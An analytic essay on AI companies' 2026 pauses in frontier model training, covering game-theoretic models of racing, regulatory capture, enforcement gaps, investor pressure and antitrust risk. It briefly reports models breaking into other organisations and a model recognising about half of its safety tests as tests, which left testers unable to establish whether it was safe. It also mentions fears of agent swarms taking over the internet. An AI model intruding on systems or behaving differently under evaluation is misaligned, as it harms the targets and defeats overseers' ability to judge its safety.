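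That month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. On 28 September it also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

On 29 September, Anthropic and several other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, who had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord also recommends steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators.

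In that second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

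A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose raising the limits in steps, with each company showing it has adequate safeguards before passing the next one. They would measure progress partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

### How much time the pauses buy

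Amodei called six weeks very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

Anthropic may sell its next model six weeks later, but modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low.

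The waiting period Amodei wants might do more. It would legally require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled how it would affect when superintelligence arrives, and Lifland modelled its effect on two earlier milestones.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
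|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Lifland's second row covers waits of 60 to 90 days. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. The delays are modest because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

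The evaluation group METR looked at Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

### Were the companies deterring each other?

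In public, the companies mostly worried about what rivals would do if they themselves slowed down. Altman and Brockman wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they did not know whether other companies were following comparable standards. Competition was pushing them to release sooner, which is the equivalent of attacking. If deterrence explained the slowdown, they would have held back for fear of what a rival would do to them if they went faster.

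One OpenAI policy resembles a deterrent. In 2025 the company reserved the right to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar ones. A rival that expected OpenAI to do this would expect only a short advantage from omitting safeguards. But Rodriguez sees the policy as a sign of how competition weakens safety rules, and nobody has shown that it made a competitor more careful. Loosening safeguards would also increase a danger that OpenAI itself faces.

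Fear of a shared accident fits the timing better. OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face hack. Between late July and September, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations. Amodei wrote that every company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

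This fear can make a company want restraint without being enough to produce it. Suppose a serious accident at either of two companies would cost each of them 100, through damage, lost customers or a ban. A company that races has a 10% chance of causing one, and a company that slows down has a 4% chance but loses 8 in sales. If both race, the chance of at least one accident is 19%. If one slows down, the chance falls to 13.6%, which reduces that company's expected accident losses by 5.4, less than the 8 it gives up in sales. So both race, and each expects to lose 19. If both slowed down, each would expect to lose 15.8, including the lost sales.

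*Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in this prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma explains why companies would ask for rules that bind everyone. Amodei wants Congress to write them into law, while OpenAI asks for shared standards so that cautious companies do not fall behind. But OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's delay came before any such rules. Either those companies consider an accident more harmful than it is in the example, or pausing set them back less.

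The pauses may indeed have required little sacrifice, and they had commercial benefits. Amodei has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a reputation for responsible practices attracts staff and customers until competitors copy those practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic. A company that delays pretraining can also use the chips for other work, such as serving customers.

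Anthropic also delayed its model to protect its model weights from theft. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. A company that pauses to do this work is protecting its lead.

Governments may have deterred the companies more than the companies deterred each other. In September members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz thought a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. A company that slows down for this reason fears losing the right to train its next model.

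### Regulatory capture and missing enforcement

Since 2025, David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. On 12 September he challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, everyone would know that they were seeking regulatory capture or trying to influence the election. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei was arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic.

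Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. In August Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn. If audits and paperwork cost every developer $65 million a year, that would be 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue but 13% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. In October critics gained another argument when someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise the bill, including the part on overriding state laws.

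UA.News also quotes a defence from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation openly and much of the public distrusts the industry. Amodei's published proposals would bind Anthropic too, let states pass stricter laws, and leave companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. These terms are some evidence against capture, though Congress may pass something quite different.

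The complaint about enforcement is harder to answer. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. In a discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The delay is weak as a costly signal because a less careful company could have made the same announcement.

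The companies also kept releasing products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released its Astra model even though, according to Rodriguez, outside testers had told the company they could not establish whether it was safe, partly because it recognised about half of their tests as tests.

Amodei's answer is the embedded evaluators, who can check whether a company does what it says. Anthropic has started working with them, but thezvi writes that their access falls short of the original promise because companies also want to protect trade secrets. Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

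OpenAI's limits have a similar weakness. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Altman and Brockman do not explain what would happen to a company that went over the limit. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier.

The companies can point to real sacrifices. Anthropic kept its Mythos model back from February to June, and Amodei says it probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Amodei agrees with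 the critics that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone.

### What heavy investment does

A company that has spent heavily on AI usually has more to lose from an accident or a ban. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November. Its market value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled around $1.3 trillion. Most of that value depends on what investors expect the company to earn from future models, so a ban on training them would be very costly.

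In the accident example, suppose the leading company would now lose 200 from an accident and its follower only 50. The other figures stay the same.

| | Saved by slowing down if the other races | Saved by slowing down if the other slows down too | Cost of slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10.8 | 11.5 | 8 |
| Follower | 2.7 | 2.9 | 8 |

Whatever the other does, the leader slows down and the follower races. The leader would still gain 11.5 from a law that made the follower slow down, while the follower would lose about 5. A leader that sincerely fears an accident will therefore ask for much the same law as one that wants to hold back its competitors, so the request alone cannot reveal the leader's motive.

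Heavy spending also creates pressure to keep going. Money already spent on data centres is a sunk cost, but lenders still expect repayment and shareholders expect growth. AI shares fell after the statements of 12 September. Axios had estimated in July that about 40% of the stock market depended on AI, so any slowdown would affect many people's savings. If investors punish a slowdown, the cost of slowing down in the table rises, and above 10.8 the leader starts racing too.

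Investors did not clearly punish Anthropic for its delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but a major index provider was adding the company to its indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the delay. Altman's decision to keep OpenAI private for longer at least spared it daily pressure from stock market investors.

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies able to spend billions on developing frontier models, and describes three of them as having had little success for their money. Companies that have spent a great deal and are still behind may welcome a slowdown by the leaders, because it gives them time to catch up. That could be one reason Musk endorsed the September essay.

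Followers with cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, have less at risk because they have spent less and nobody can ruin them by stealing weights they give away. Chinese companies release many of these models and would escape an American ban on training. Amodei accepts that American companies will fall behind if they slow down by more than their lead over China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times dismissed Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

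A follower with less at stake can still depend on the leader. Some developers train their models on the answers of more advanced ones, a method called *distillation*. If the leaders stop releasing better models, these followers have less to copy and may slow down too. thezvi thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, partly because he doubts that China would advance the frontier much by itself.

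### Suppliers that profit from the race

Chip makers have different interests from AI companies. Nvidia sells to nearly all the competitors, so it profits whichever of them wins. If a slowdown delayed a new data centre by a year, Nvidia would be paid for the chips a year later. It bears less of the risk of overbuilding than its buyers do, because it is paid for the chips it has delivered even if the buyer never earns back the cost.

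The kind of slowdown matters to Nvidia. A law could limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable, which might directly reduce demand for Nvidia's chips, or it could block particular models until they had better safeguards. Lifland and his colleagues favour limits on computing power, while Amodei prefers to block models. But Anthropic also wants the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, so Nvidia would lose customers under either law. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI.

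A catastrophe that led to a ban on large training runs would also hurt Nvidia, which has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia therefore has some reason to want its customers to be careful, but it gains from each extra order now and would share the harm from an accident with everyone else. Musk has mixed incentives because he competes with Anthropic and also rents computers to it.

### When an agreement to slow down may be illegal

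Six days after the statements of 12 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on restraints of trade, but it lets each of them watch the others and decide independently how to act. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs alleging such an agreement must give facts that suggest one, beyond parallel behaviour. Three endorsements of an essay within nine hours could be evidence of an understanding, or the endorsers could have read the essay and agreed with it. The companies' later pauses look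 uncoordinated, since they differed in timing, length and form.

Good intentions would be a poor defence if the companies had made an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, supposedly because cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Regulators also have reason to distrust companies that agree to hold back technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

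Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before working on safety. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

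The law therefore leaves more room for unspoken restraint than for an open agreement with clear terms and inspections. But unspoken restraint works best when each side can quickly see what the other is doing, and AI companies mostly can't. OpenAI has begun to publish its perplexity scores, which could help if others did too, although a cartel could use the same figures to check on its members. If a law required companies to slow down, they would not need an agreement with each other to do so, which gives Anthropic another reason to ask Congress for such a law.
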